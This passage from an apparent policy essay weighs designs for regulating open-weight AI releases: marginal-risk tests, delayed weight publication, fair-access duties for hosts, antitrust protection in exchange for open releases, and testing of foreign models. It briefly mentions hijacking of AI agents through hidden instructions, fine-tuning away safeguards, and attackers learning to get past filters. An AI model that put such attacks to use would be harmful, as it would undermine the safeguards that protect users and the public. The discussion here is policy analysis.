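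A marginal-risk test would leave more room for open release. If attackers could already complete 50% of the attacks with models available online, the rule might let a release add up to 20 percentage points, for a limit of 70%. An open model that could complete about 78% without safeguards would pass, so an American developer could match its Chinese competitors. But that release would raise the starting point for the next one to about 70%, and the next limit to 90%. A series of releases that each pass the test could eventually remove the restriction.

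The FRONTIER Act partly prevents this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't use the exclusion to justify its model by citing a rival's open release. This protects the limit, but it also means an American release is treated as dangerous even when an equivalent Chinese model is already online.

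Equal testing also rewards developers who make open models safer. A company might pass by leaving dangerous biological material out of the training data, or by finding safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Under a ban, that work wouldn't earn it the right to publish. The cost of testing and the wait for it are still unsolved problems. A test that takes the same staff and money for every model is hardest on small developers, so the government would probably have to pay for it or exempt weaker models.

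### Publishing after a delay

Under a delay rule, a developer could offer a model through an API immediately but publish the weights only after the model had passed its tests. Competitors would still get the weights eventually, so any advantage to the leaders would be temporary.

In the earlier price example, the leader can charge $4.50 per million tokens instead of $2.50 if the rival's $4 model isn't available. Suppose the leader sells its 1,000 trillion tokens evenly over two years and the rival publishes its model six months late. Customers would pay the leader an extra $500 million, compared with $2 billion if the rival never published. If the rival sold hosted access at cost during the delay, the leader couldn't raise its price at all, though customers would still have to wait to modify the model or move it to another host.

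For software flaws, the wait helps if defenders use the hosted model during that time to find and fix weaknesses. Hosting first also lets the developer see what people try to do with the model, though users with harmful plans may hold back while they are being watched.

The main problem is deciding when the delay ends. If a developer must wait until its model passes and no strong open model can pass, the delay is permanent. Slow officials can have much the same effect, as when Hush-A-Phone waited almost seven years for its first answer. The White House framework's 30-day limit is a useful precedent, but a law would also have to decide what happens when the tester misses the deadline. If there are too few testers, allowing publication would put the public at risk, while forbidding it would hold up the developer. A reasonable middle course would allow publication unless the tester had produced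 written evidence of a specific danger, in which case the tester would get a short extension to finish.

A delay also does little when foreign developers don't wait. If a comparable Chinese model appeared during the six months, attackers would have it, and the American developer would have lost customers for nothing. The rule could end the delay automatically in that case, if officials could quickly judge which models are comparable.

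### Fair access to hosted models

Another approach leaves the weights private and limits what the host may do to its customers. A fair-access duty could require a host to publish its prices, treat similar customers alike, give written reasons for refusing or dropping a customer, and keep supplying a dropped customer during an appeal. Early versions of SB 1047 contained such a pricing rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks.

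Such a duty deals most directly with dependence on the host. A start-up whose coding tool competed with the host's own could demand the terms that other customers get, and would have time to move if the host dropped it. The duty would do less about price, because a host could comply while charging everyone $4.50. Customers still could not inspect the weights or run the model on their own machines.

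The regulator would have to judge refusals that hosts justify on safety grounds, which the disputes of 2026 show would be difficult. In the Cursor case, it would have had eleven weeks between the notice and the first deadline to decide whether SpaceX was likely to distil OpenAI's models and what protections would be enough. To judge Fable 5's limits on AI development work, it would have needed Anthropic's evidence that they prevented harm. If a security company complained that Anthropic had kept it out of Project Glasswing, the regulator would have to compare that company with the members. A regulator without its own engineers would probably accept whatever the host told it, as the FCC did with AT&T for years, and its approval would make the refusal harder to challenge.

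The duty would also need exceptions. A host that had to keep serving every account during an appeal would supply the networks of fake accounts that Anthropic has reported. If the host had to explain exactly why a filter blocked a request, it would teach attackers how to get past the filter. The host may also lack the computing power to serve everyone. The regulator could let a host suspend a customer at once on evidence of fraud or danger, then require it to justify the suspension within days.

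Fair-access rules make most sense alongside an API-only mandate, since the mandate would remove the alternatives that now restrain hosts. If there is no mandate, a customer who dislikes a host's terms can often use an open-weight model instead, without a regulator's help.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Without that protection, competition law might treat rivals as a cartel if they share information about customers and agree to block some of them. The institute proposes that a company claiming the protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk tests.

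Unlike the other designs, this one would create open models as well as permit them. The institute argues that American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them. If releases were regular, the leading developers would supply some of the models that compete with their own.

The price example shows that the leading companies would resist releasing models better than the Chinese ones. If customers can already download a Chinese model worth $4, a leader that publishes its own model worth $4 can still charge $2.50 for its flagship. If it publishes one worth $4.50, the most it can charge falls to $2. The institute wants releases that are strong enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It accepts that the range of models meeting all these conditions may be narrow. If a law left the quality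 of the releases to the companies, they would probably publish the weakest models that qualified.

The institute cites a 2025 CAISI study as evidence that openness and security can go together. In the study, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. This is good evidence about the safety of honest users, but it doesn't show what a malicious user could do after fine-tuning the safeguards away. The independent tests would therefore face the same difficulty as any other test of open models.

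The antitrust protection could strengthen the incumbents. When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing power. But if the companies shared lists of suspected distillers and acted on them together, a start-up that one of them wrongly accused could lose all its suppliers. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the protection to evidence of fraud and theft, excluding any agreement on prices or ordinary customers, and giving accused companies an appeal. That would again need a regulator able to judge refusals to supply. Independent open-weight developers might also struggle to compete with models that the richest companies publish for free, although their customers would gain.

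### Foreign models under domestic rules

None of the four designs would stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and the AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so in principle both could apply to Moonshot. But they would be harder to enforce against a developer that has no assets in the jurisdiction and can post its files from abroad.

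Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. An obvious target for domestic rules is companies that host foreign models for others. A government could require tests before American hosts sold access to a Chinese model, which would put Chinese and American models on similar terms. Criminals could still download the files, so the tests would mainly help businesses worried about backdoors or unsafe code.

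If each host had to pay for its own tests, small hosts would leave the market, and the competition that keeps open models cheap would weaken. The government could avoid this by testing each model once and publishing the result for every host to use. CAISI already does some of this work, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation because the weights are public.
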